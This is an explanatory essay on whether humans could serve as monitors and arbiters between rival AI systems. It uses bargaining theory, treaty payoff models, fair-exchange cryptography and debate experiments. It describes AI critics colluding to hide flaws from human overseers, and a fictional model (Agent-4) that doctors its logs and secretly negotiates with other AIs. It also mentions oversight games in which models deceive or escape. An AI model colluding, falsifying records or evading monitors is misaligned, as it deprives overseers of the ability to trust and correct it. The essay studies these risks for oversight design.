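# Humans as Neutral Arbiters and Monitors Between Rival AI Systems

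## What do rival AI systems need a third party for?

Humans might one day serve as neutral monitors and arbiters between rival AI systems. They would inspect what each side does, witness its promises and decide disputes about those promises. The idea assumes several AI systems powerful enough to bargain on their own behalf, with different aims and little reason to believe one another. No such arrangement exists, so judging the idea means drawing on the theory of war, game theory, cryptography and the history of arms control, which all developed to address other problems.

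An AI bloc is one or more AI systems, with the hardware and people they command, that act together towards shared goals. Two blocs may each have their own data centres and buy chips mainly because the other does. Both would rather spend those resources elsewhere, so both would gain from a treaty that capped computing hardware. But neither can see inside the other's buildings, so a bloc that complies may face a rival that signs the treaty and keeps running unlisted chips at another site.

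### Why a deal that suits both sides can fail

Political scientists have long studied the same problem between states rather than AI blocs. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) reasons that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. At even odds, each expects $30 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon defends two explanations for why rational leaders might still fail to reach a deal.

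One obstacle to agreement is private information, together with a reason to lie about it. If each side is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Sharing what they know would resolve the disagreement, but each side gains from looking stronger than it is, or from hiding its strength until it strikes, so neither can take the other's word. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. The Japanese knew far better how good their army had become, but they couldn't convince the Russians, who had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

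The other obstacle, the commitment problem, arises even when nobody hides anything. A deal that both sides would prefer fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who blocks the cars behind while waiting for a parking space. The driver would let them pass if they could promise not to take the space. Fearon's own example is two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Without "an effective sheriff", neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other is killed.

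This problem gets worse as the advantage of attacking first grows. Side A wins with probability p_f if it attacks first and p_s if it attacks second, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of war as shares of what is at stake. Fearon shows that no peaceful settlement is self-enforcing once p_f − p_s exceeds c_A + c_B. For example, if attacking first raises A's chance of winning from 30% to 80%, the two sides' combined costs of war must be at least half the value of what is in dispute. Otherwise, at least one side will want to attack under any settlement.

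Growth causes a similar difficulty. Suppose A will be stronger next period than it is now. A will then demand more, everyone knows it, and A cannot bind its future self. Let p₁ and p₂ be A's chances of winning now and later, and let d be the discount factor, the weight a party gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. In Fearon's model B attacks at once whenever

d·p₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − d)².

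An example with invented numbers shows how easily that happens. Suppose A's chances rise from 50% to 80%, d is 0.9, and B's losses from war equal one whole period's stakes. Fighting now is worth 4 to B. The most generous peace A can credibly offer is everything today plus whatever A's new strength leaves over afterwards, which is worth 1.9 to B. B would therefore fight now even if it expected no attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon adds that a rising power can therefore have good reason to limit its own strength, if it can do so reliably. A cap on hardware is one such limit.

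(Fearon also allowed for a third obstacle, disputes over things that nobody can divide, and found it less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems too.)

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* brings AI into this literature by applying the bargaining model to a conflict between AI systems and humanity. He expects both obstacles to be unusually severe. Test scores do not convert into odds of victory, an AI system's plans emerge from a training process that people cannot read, and there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Power may also shift quickly, because more data and computing power make models predictably better, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI systems may come to improve AI systems. Some bargains would themselves shift power, since even a limited right to self-improvement would make an AI system somewhat stronger.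 His remedies include better measurement of capabilities and caps on their growth.

Goldstein does not write about rival AI blocs, and his arguments apply to them to varying degrees. His argument about growth still holds, and may be stronger, because either bloc could leap ahead. His worry that humans and AI systems lack matching things to spare or trade (there may be no AI cities to match human ones) mostly does not apply, because two blocs with data centres can accept matching caps. His argument about information applies in part, because two systems with similar training might well interpret the same evidence in the same way, but neither would have the evidence about the other's data centres. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two obstacles to states racing towards superintelligence and rates commitment as the more dangerous.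 All of these arguments rest on a model, as nobody has observed a bargain between AI blocs.

### A hardware treaty in numbers

The treaty between the two blocs makes a convenient worked example. The payoffs are invented and serve only as an illustration. In each period each bloc either complies with the cap or secretly arms:

| | Rival complies | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc complies** | 3 | 0 |
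| **Bloc arms** | 5 | 1 |

Each entry is the payoff to the bloc named on the left. In a single period, each bloc does better by arming, whatever its rival does, so both arm and get 1, although both would have received 3 if neither had armed.

The two sides can sustain cooperation if the game repeats. Suppose both comply until one discovers a breach, after which cooperation ends for good and each side gets 1 in every later period. The detection rate, q, is the chance that a breach is discovered in a given period. Suppose also that the victim doesn't notice its loss until the breach is discovered. Otherwise it would detect every breach from its payoff of 0, and q would always be 1. This assumption seems fair for hardware, where a bloc may learn that it has fallen behind long after its rival pulled ahead.

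Now compare one period of cheating with one period of compliance. The cheat collects 5 where it would have had 3, a gain of 2. With probability q the rival finds out, and from the next period on the cheat gets 1 where it would have had 3, a loss of 2 each time. Discounted to the present, that stream of losses is 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which sums to 2d/(1 − d). Compliance pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

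q × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, which simplifies to q ≥ (1 − d)/d.

A bloc that plans to keep cheating until it is caught faces the same threshold, because its choice is the same in every period.

At d = 0.9 the detection threshold is 0.11, so a patient bloc keeps the treaty even if nearly nine in ten breaches would go unnoticed in the period when they happen. At d = 0.6 the threshold is 0.67. At d = 0.5 detection must be certain, and below 0.5 no detection rate is high enough to sustain the treaty. The discount factor depends on patience, but it also falls when a bloc doubts that there will be a next period, for instance because it expects to win or lose outright soon.

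### What each kind of outsider adds

A trusted third party is an outsider whom both sides of an agreement rely on to observe, judge or carry out part of it. These jobs affect different numbers in the example.

A monitor checks whether an agreement is kept and reports what it finds, which raises q, the probability that a breach is detected. Suppose that d is 0.6, so the treaty needs a q of about 0.67 to hold, and that each bloc's own spying would find a breach with probability 0.3. The treaty then fails. If a monitor independently finds 60% of breaches, a breach escapes both with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so q rises to 0.72 and the treaty holds. At d = 0.9, the same monitor would make no difference, because the treaty needs a q of only 0.11 and spying alone exceeds that. A monitor is therefore useful, and can charge for its work, only where the blocs' own detection falls short and the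 monitor raises q enough for the treaty to hold. If the blocs could read each other's code or inspect each other's minds, their own detection might never fall short.

Monitors also help when the facts that would settle an argument are too dangerous to show, as they were for Japan in 1904. Schneier describes the simplest remedy in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*. Alice and Bob want to know who earns more without telling each other what they earn, so each privately tells a third person, who announces the answer. Similarly, a monitor of data centres could report "within the cap" without revealing their locations. The drawback is that the third party then knows both sides' secrets.

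An arbiter decides a dispute about an agreement, and need not have the power to enforce its decision. The example as it stands has no work for an arbiter, since nobody in it ever makes a mistake. Real inspections produce ambiguous findings: a shipment of chips that turns out to be spare parts, a spike in power use with an innocent cause. Let f be the chance that a false alarm ends the treaty in a period when both sides complied. Honest blocs now expect less from the treaty, because it may collapse anyway. Compliance also buys less safety, because it lowers the chance of collapse only from q to f. Run the sums again and the threshold becomes

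q ≥ (1 − d)/d + 2f.

Each percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by two points. With a false-alarm rate f of 0.1, the patient bloc's threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.31 and the impatient bloc's from 0.67 to 0.87. Once f exceeds one in six, no detection rate is high enough for the impatient bloc. An arbiter that distinguishes honest accidents from breaches lowers f. It doesn't need the power to enforce its rulings, provided that the blocs make their next move depend on them.

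A guarantor can punish a breach. Let F be the present value of the punishment to the cheat, on top of the loss of future cooperation. The condition for compliance becomes q × (2d/(1 − d) + F) ≥ 2. At d = 0.6, a penalty of 3 halves the required detection rate from 0.67 to 0.33, and a large enough penalty makes the treaty work even for a bloc with no interest in the future. The gunslingers need a guarantor because repetition can't deter betrayal when a successful betrayal removes the only party that would have retaliated.

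Better monitoring cannot always replace a guarantor. In 1914, Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans to avert a preventive attack. Fearon argues that, even leaving aside the serious difficulty of monitoring it, this promise would have been worthless because a stronger Russia would have openly pressed its advantage and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Two AI blocs face the same problem if they expect one of them to surge ahead. A guarantor still depends on detection, since it never punishes anyone if q, the chance of detecting cheating, is zero. It must also be strong enough to hurt a bloc that has just profited from cheating, whereas monitors and arbiters can be far weaker than the parties they serve.

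### Why two parties cannot swap secrets fairly on their own

Cryptographers found a different reason for needing third parties. Suppose the two blocs agree to exchange full registers of their hardware so that each can check the other. A register is as useful to an attacker as to an inspector, and neither bloc can take its register back once the other has a copy. Each therefore has a reason to want the other to send first.

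In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner set out Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi's 1980 proof that no procedure between the two parties alone can guarantee a strongly fair exchange, one that can never end with one party holding the other's item while an honest partner has nothing. Suppose such a procedure exists, with messages going back and forth in rounds. It has to finish, so there is some round n in which A first has enough to reconstruct B's item. B distrusts A, and will take part in round n only if B already has enough from an earlier round to reconstruct A's item. But B could then have stopped before round n, holding A's item while A did not have B's, so the procedure was not strongly fair.

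Breaking the items into small pieces changes when one side can gain by quitting, but doesn't remove the opportunity. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, showed that a similar problem arises in coin tossing, where there is nothing to steal. Suppose two parties toss a coin over a telephone line to choose which of two data centres inspectors will enter next. Either may hang up at any point, and the other must still settle on heads or tails, so each always keeps a fallback result. The two fallbacks are independent before the first message and should agree by the end. At each step in between, one party sees its new fallback before the other has caught up, and can quit if it dislikes the result. Cleve proved that in a procedure of r rounds on which honest parties always agree, some strategy of this kind shifts the odds by at least 1/(8r + 2).

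For a hundred rounds that is about an eighth of a percentage point, which would hardly matter in an inspection lottery. But this is only the minimum, and the procedure Cleve could offer had a larger bias, which shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. He notes that even this is good enough for many purposes. He also cites procedures with negligible bias, under standard cryptographic assumptions, as long as fewer than half of the participants are faulty. If one of two parties cheats, exactly half are faulty. Adding an honest third party reduces that share to a third and makes the coin toss safe, unless the third party sides with the cheat.

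Exchanging goods fairly is harder than tossing a coin fairly. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that a fair exchange is impossible without an identified participant that everyone trusts in advance, even on a synchronous network, where message delays are limited. With such a participant, the solution is almost trivial. Both blocs send their registers to the third party, which checks each against what the other bloc was promised and then forwards both or neither. According to Pagnia and colleagues, the parties must know what procedure the third party follows, so that it cannot conspire with one of them, and it must eventually answer when they call. The checks can also be abused if each bloc supplies its own software to test the other's register, because that software could send a copy of the register back to its own bloc and then report a failed test.

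The third party need not handle every transaction. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a procedure for swapping digital signatures in which the third party steps in only if one player cheats or crashes, much like an arbiter on call. Either player can always force a timely and fair end without the other's cooperation. Such schemes work because the third party can supply what is missing. For instance, a bloc might send its register in encrypted form, along with a copy of the key that only the third party can unlock. If the bloc then breaks off the exchange, the third party unlocks the key for the side that kept its word.

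The impossibility proofs cover a single exchange between parties who will never deal again and who face no outside penalty. If either condition is relaxed, the conclusion weakens. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, which puts reputation, third parties and other safeguards into one game-theoretic framework, reports that what is possible depends on the setting and the kind of third party available. The hardware treaty illustrates this, since at d = 0.9, two blocs that can each catch one breach in nine need no outside help. They could swap their registers a page at a time, with the rest of the relationship at stake on each page. The problem returns if both know which page is the last, or if a single page is worth more than all future dealings. Courts reduce the problem for human traders, since a cheated party can sue, but two blocs under no common authority would have no court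 to go to.

So rival systems most need a third party when the stakes are large, the exchange can't be undone, and they expect few future dealings with each other. The proofs do not require the third party to be human. Pagnia and colleagues envision a computer with secured hardware, running code that experts have inspected, and they note that trusting this machine means trusting those experts.

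## What roles have been proposed for humans?

Hardly anyone has proposed that independent AI systems should use humans as a third party between them. The cryptographer Wei Dai asked as early as 2008 who that third party would be, but a brief search of the web and of preprints found no full-length argument for giving humans the role. The closest proposals address other problems. Some aim to keep powerful AI systems in check by setting them against each other, and need a human to decide what to do with the results. Others set out rules for commercial AI agents or for treaties between states, and include a task for humans.

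### Drexler's competing advisers

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes that humans choose and oversee plans drafted by competing AI systems, so that nobody needs to build a single superintelligent agent and rely on it to behave well. If a city wanted a flood barrier, for example, several AI systems would compete to draft designs and criticise each other's drafts. Humans would choose a design, with advice from other systems that compete to find faults in it. Specialised agents would then build it in small steps, while other systems monitored the budget and milestones and reported to the humans, who could change the plan. Drexler recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish his version of the idea around 1990.

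The obvious danger is collusion. A critic might keep quiet about a trap in a design, and the humans would approve it. Drexler lists conditions that make such collusion easier or harder:

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors |
| A plot that works even if some refuse to join | A plot that fails unless everyone joins |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
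| Free communication | Few, limited channels |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | One-off decisions and little visibility |
| Common knowledge of all this | No shared knowledge of the situation |

A designer can arrange most of what the right-hand column lists, and often has ordinary reasons to do so. For example, adding critics helps catch mistakes and also makes a plot riskier. If each critic independently had a 10% chance of exposing the plot, two critics would expose it 19% of the time and twenty would expose it 88% of the time. Independence matters because twenty copies of one model might all stay silent together.

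Two rival AI blocs do not fit the right-hand column well. There are only two of them, and no designer controls what they say to each other. They deal with each other repeatedly, and a monitor makes their conduct easier to see. The hardware treaty needed this combination of repeated dealings and detection, but the same combination would sustain a secret bargain against the humans just as well. The humans' advantages are that the blocs want different things and that either could expose the other.

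Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject schemes of this kind. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the humans to a few children governing a city of feuding sociopaths. The children can reward informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths can take the chest. The comparison assumes sociopaths who remember, plan and meet in private, and Drexler argues that nobody has to build the parts of his architecture that way. Independent blocs would already do all of this, so the comparison fits them better than Drexler's architecture does.

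### Brin's informers

In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 WIRED essay, the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin argues that only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating, so people should give them reasons to inform on each other.

That requires an identifiable party to accuse, so Brin would have every AI system above a certain level of ability register under one identity and keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of hardware. The system could do most of its work elsewhere. The kernel would act like a driving licence, which customers and rivals could check by sending it a query. He wants something physical because he expects AI systems to learn to forge identity codes, and perhaps to defeat the blockchains (shared ledgers designed to resist tampering) that look secure today. Weaker systems would need a registered one to vouch for them.

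Enforcement would mostly be commercial. People, institutions and other AI systems would refuse to deal with anything that failed the check, and an AI system that exposed a wrongdoer could earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources. A system could lose its kernel through a lawsuit, or because the owner of the host computer disowned it. It would then have to find another host that the public trusts, return in a reformed version, or operate as an outlaw.

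In Brin's scheme, humans own host computers, help pay the rewards, withhold their business and have some say in what counts as bad behaviour, but they aren't judges. He declines to describe the courtroom in which one AI system would accuse another, and he wants the arrangement to keep working after human regulators fall behind. Brin (2026), in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'*, complains that the chatbot missed his main point, which is how to make AI systems hold each other accountable "even after the corporations and governments lose control". An extract from the book, Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, raises the bleaker prospect that people without capital might have to work as "identity managers for top AIs".

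An AI bloc with its own data centres may not need the memory that humans offer as a reward. A human boycott would not hurt it much either, unless other AI systems joined in.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a stricter form of the boycott, in which AI agents would refuse to trade with any agent not backed by a legal entity under human oversight. An entity backed only by other AI agents would not count. Two AI blocs independent of human oversight would both be boycotted, and the humans who enforced the rule could hardly also witness agreements between the blocs.

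### A hearing in fiction

The most detailed picture of humans presiding over rival AI systems comes from a fictional scenario from 2026 that reworks *AI 2027*, an earlier story from the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, researchers suspect that an AI system named Agent-4 is secretly working against the company that made it. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's leading model, to examine each other.

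The US Department of Energy presides, obtaining both systems' memories and logs and running copies of each in isolation from the rest to prevent collusion, much as Drexler would advise. In a week, the two systems carry out hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. Elara-3 correctly becomes confident that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has already doctored its logs, and it casts doubt on Elara-3 by pointing to the most suspicious episodes in its record.

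The human experts find the results ambiguous. Their pooled assessment is that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, so the White House shuts it down. The experts are right, but this does them little good because hackers have already taken a copy of Agent-4 to China.

The confusion and the verdict are both fictional, so the episode is not evidence of how real experts would do. Experiments with human judges offer better evidence on that. In the story, the hearing depends heavily on the government's custody of the AI systems. The government can demand their memories, isolate their copies and switch off the loser. Neither AI system asked for the hearing, and the government is hardly neutral, since Agent-4 threatens it too. Later, when Agent-4 and a Chinese ally want a settlement, they contact Elara-3 directly. The three agree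 on how to divide outer space with no human presiding, though Elara-3 then reports the talks to the White House.

### Four jobs

**Inspecting sites.** States have used human inspectors for decades. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines how governments could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, and a hardware treaty between AI blocs would need similar checks. Two rival states seldom call in a neutral body, however. *Who Watches?* (Uppsala University, 2026) compared arms-control treaties and found that 58 of 61 two-party mechanisms (95%) rely on the parties' own inspectors, compared with 53% of mechanisms with more parties. Neutral bodies become useful when there are too many mutual inspections to coordinate, and rivals find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

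If AI blocs behaved like states, two of them would probably send their own inspectors, while a dozen might want an agency to do the inspecting. Software could also do some of this work. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is genuine without revealing the data.

In the 2026 scenario, human inspectors serve AI systems without knowing it. They work in data centres, where they enforce a treaty between governments that limits the fast links between chips. The AI systems rely on the same treaty to protect their secret division of space.

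**Witnessing a transaction.** A witness confirms who took part and what changed hands. The owner of a computer that hosts a Soul Kernel would confirm who took part, by vouching that an AI system is who it claims to be. Recent proposals tend to replace the human who confirms what changed hands. Schneier, who wrote about human trusted third parties in 1993, discusses research in which AI systems would take over their job, partly because people could audit how an AI system had processed the secrets it received, which they can't do with a human witness's memory.

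*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives humans the job of **judging between conflicting claims** in a market of AI agents. Ruan and Zhang, who work for a blockchain foundation, divide the market's government into branches. The agents write the working rules as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out their own terms. Ordinary software executes those rules, and humans adjudicate. The adjudicators can see the audit trail and the voting record, and penalties reach the human who owns the offending agent. Only humans can change the founding rules. If humans are slow to act on a warning, automatic freezes stop the suspect work.

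Slowness is a problem for any human judge of machines. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts between organisations whose agents trade with each other name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods for large commitments. A cheated party could then contest or undo a deal, "though only at human speed". That may be fast enough for a data centre that takes a year to build, but too slow for a cyberattack that is over in an hour.

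Competition between AI systems can help a judge who knows less than they do. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Irving and colleagues in which AI systems debated about pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. When the debating agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. But this judge was a program, and the debaters could not alter the picture, whereas Agent-4 could alter its logs.

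**Holding a key or veto.** In Drexler's proposal, humans can veto any plan because none goes ahead until they choose it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a narrower veto, requiring an agent to get explicit approval from the person or organisation it acts for before it makes an irreversible or high-value transaction. A bloc might want such a restriction on itself, because its promise not to switch on new chips would be easier to believe if it needed an outsider's key to do so. Dafoe and colleagues list handing decisions to a trusted third party as one way agents can commit themselves. They don't require that party to be human, and they note that smart contracts and trusted hardware let people delegate increasingly sophisticated commitments to non-human entities.

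The table shows whom the humans would serve in the closest counterpart to each job and who would have decided they should do it.

| Job | Closest counterpart | Whom the humans serve | Their power | Who chooses the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites | Treaty inspectors | States | Enter, look and report | Governments |
| Witnessing a transaction | Owners of computers that host Soul Kernels | Anyone who deals with the AI system | Vouch for it or disown it | Humans set the rules; an AI system may look for a new host |
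| Judging claims | Adjudicators in a market of AI agents | The agents' owners | Penalise owners and change the founding rules | Human designers |
| Judging claims (fiction) | The Department of Energy | The US government | Advise on which system to shut down | The President |
| Holding a veto | People who choose plans or approve transactions | Themselves or their employer | Refuse | Humans |

### Supervising AI systems and working for them

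Brin's proposal comes closest to having AI systems hire humans, because a system that loses one human host can look for another. In the other proposals, humans choose the arrangement, mostly for their own protection.

Supervisors who own an AI system can read its logs, test copies of it and switch it off. Arbiters hired by two independent blocs would see only what the blocs showed them, and either bloc could dismiss them. A supervisor is safe if the AI systems cannot collude, but a hired arbiter is useful only if both sides want an honest ruling. A supervisor can also openly put human interests first, whereas an arbiter who did so would lose the job.

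Even proposals that put humans between rival AI systems give them a side instead of making them neutral. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* discusses playing AI systems off against each other by making it in each system's interest to betray the others and cooperate with humans. A commenter suggests instead that partly aligned systems would form a coalition around humanity, and that misaligned ones might then form a coalition against it.

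*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, comes closest to replying directly to the idea of hired human arbiters, and it rejects the idea. It responds to the hope that AI systems will need laws and so leave humans and their property alone, which is related to Assadi's argument about property rights. It argues that AI systems might inspect each other's minds, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI system that both trust, and that humans lack the skill to take part in such deals.

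That leaves open whether independent AI systems would pay humans for anything. AI systems could plausibly give people work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats an AI agent delegating to a human as one of its basic cases, and notes that software already assigns jobs and sets targets for workers in ride-hailing and logistics. However, firms own that software, so the workers still serve other humans.

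Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, considers what might happen without an owner. She disputes the common claim that AI systems would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. She guesses that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food, which is less than a human sweeper costs. She argues that this trade fails because nobody can explain it to the ants. AI systems could explain a deal to humans, so Grace thinks humans might keep some niche uses for a while, though probably not permanently.

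She doesn't mention arbitration, which is harder to sell than sweeping. Anyone can see whether a floor is clean, but a bloc that loses a dispute may have no way to tell a fair ruling from a mistaken or corrupt one. Tomašev and colleagues observe that when work is that hard to check, whoever delegates it needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight.

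## Could humans tell whether an AI system was keeping an agreement?

A ruling is valuable only if the arbiter is able to work out the right answer. Some promises, such as a limit on the number of chips in a data center, are easy to check because a person can count the chips without understanding what they compute. Deciding which of two AI systems is lying about a program is much harder, and even an honest, impartial arbiter might do no better than chance.

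### Counting chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement between governments that closely resembles the hardware treaty between two AI blocs. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify this because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and the most advanced AI systems need thousands of them.

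*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, sets out similar rules. Countries would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared sites. Each site might, for example, have to be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights so that inspectors could reach it, and they could demand a record of every chip transfer.

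At a declared site, inspectors can compare serial numbers with the records, check that nobody has broken the seals on the racks since the last visit, and measure whether the site's power use matches its declared chips. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 undeclared H100s could draw as much as 7 extra megawatts, plus power for cooling. That much extra power is hard to hide from anyone with a meter on the supply.

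Inspectors need not visit every site. Suppose a bloc has 200 declared sites and hides extra chips at two of them. If inspectors choose 20 sites at random in each period, and never overlook extra chips at a site they visit, they have a 19% chance of visiting at least one of the two. That would be enough for the patient bloc in the earlier example, which keeps the treaty when the detection rate is at least 11%. The impatient bloc keeps it only when the rate is at least 67%, so inspectors would have to visit 85 sites in each period. Putting the chips in fewer places makes inspection cheaper, as the draft treaty intends, but also gives an attacker fewer targets to hit.

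Inspectors who visit only declared sites will not find chips at undeclared ones. To find those chips, Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Outside monitors serving two AI blocs would have no intelligence agency unless a government lent them one, and they would find few whistleblowers in a bloc that employed few people.

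Inspectors would also miss clusters too small to declare. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. Running at half their top speed, they would take four years to complete 10²⁴ operations, so a single hidden cluster would pose little danger at first. But the chips could complete 10²² operations, the point at which monitoring should begin, in about 15 days. Hidden clusters would also become more dangerous as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the sixteen chips could match their four-year run in under two months.

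Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would burden industry and that verification might leak sensitive information. For two blocs that fear attack, the leaks may be the more serious problem, since an inspector who has counted a bloc's chips also knows where they are.

### Finding out what the chips do

Even a complete count of the chips does not show how they are being used, since the same chips can train a new AI system or run an old one. Scher and colleagues propose first giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips so that they can tell training from ordinary use. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some inspections, but these mechanisms are at an early stage, and an owner whose chips nobody had located could decline to install them.

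The *Tentative Draft* would require a country to hand over all the training code before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and to give inspectors supervised access to the data. If the inspectors neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days, the run could go ahead. Checking the code would be difficult if an AI system more capable than the inspectors had written it. Scher and colleagues suggest the simpler test of allowing only training methods on an approved list. Inspectors would then need to recognise an unfamiliar method, which is easier than working out what it does. A capable AI system might still disguise a new method as an approved one.

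Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods and check compliance partly through interviews with researchers. They consider this feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But an AI bloc's researchers might be AI systems, which could work in a single building and have no former colleagues for an inspector to interview. Two blocs that wanted human monitors would therefore do better to limit how many chips each may own than what each may do with them.

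### Judging between two AI systems

When inspectors find something ambiguous, each bloc will offer its own explanation, and the arbiter may not fully understand either. The best-studied method for this situation is debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a less informed judge picks one. Irving and colleagues tried it in 2018 on pictures of digits. Proponents hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong.

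Khan and colleagues (2024) reported an early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Each debater defended one of two answers and could quote from the story, and a program marked genuine quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them draft several arguments and use the most convincing one, made the judges more accurate.

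AI blocs in a dispute would know things that the arbiter did not, as Khan's debaters did in this experiment. But the debaters also had a text that neither could alter. Blocs might have no such evidence unless physical inspection supplied it, for example from sealed meters whose readings both sides accept.

Debate has produced weaker results where the debaters have no private information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 507 people across five conditions. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. In the main debate condition, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Carro and colleagues arranged the groups so that about half the participants started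 with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, still only slightly better than a coin toss. Participants who heard from a single AI adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy reached 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments into group votes and gave confident judges more weight. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Across the pooled debate conditions, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made only 27.6% of the judgments. An arbiter who ruled only when that sure would leave nearly three-quarters of disputes undecided.

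The hardware treaty gives an idea of how good an arbiter has to be. Suppose that every breach produces a suspicious finding, that one honest period in five does too, and that the treaty ends only if the arbiter rules that a breach took place. Let a be the chance that the arbiter rules correctly, whether the accused bloc is guilty or innocent. The detection rate q is then a, and the false-alarm rate f is 0.2 × (1 − a). For the impatient bloc, the earlier threshold becomes

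a ≥ 0.67 + 0.4(1 − a),

so the arbiter must be right at least 76% of the time. Khan's human judges would pass, but the judges in Carro's experiment would not, even when they voted. For the patient bloc, an arbiter who tossed a coin would be good enough to keep the treaty going, though it would end sooner than it should. None of these judges was deciding a treaty dispute, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

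Hearing from both sides seems to be better than relying on one expert. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Their final judgments tracked the truth more closely after a debate than after consulting a single adviser (a correlation of 0.41 against 0.20). The single adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

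Experiments with AI judges suggest why debate sometimes fails. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. Debate beat consultancy only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In two pairings that showed no benefit, judges did far less checking once a critic had spoken. A human arbiter might also check less after hearing from a fluent AI witness.

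In the same experiments, a single independent critique captured most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a deliberately weakened AI judge did better when the first debater could reply to the critic. With that reply, the weak judge produced nearly the same final accuracy as a normal judge without it. Humans ruling on a dispute between highly capable AI systems would be weak judges, so they should probably hear the reply too.

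### As the gap in ability grows

Humans may have to judge AI systems far more capable than those in these experiments. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the success of oversight changes as the capability gap widens. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. They related success in each game to the models' Elo ratings, a scoring system used in chess. A gap of 400 points means the stronger player should win about ten contests in eleven.

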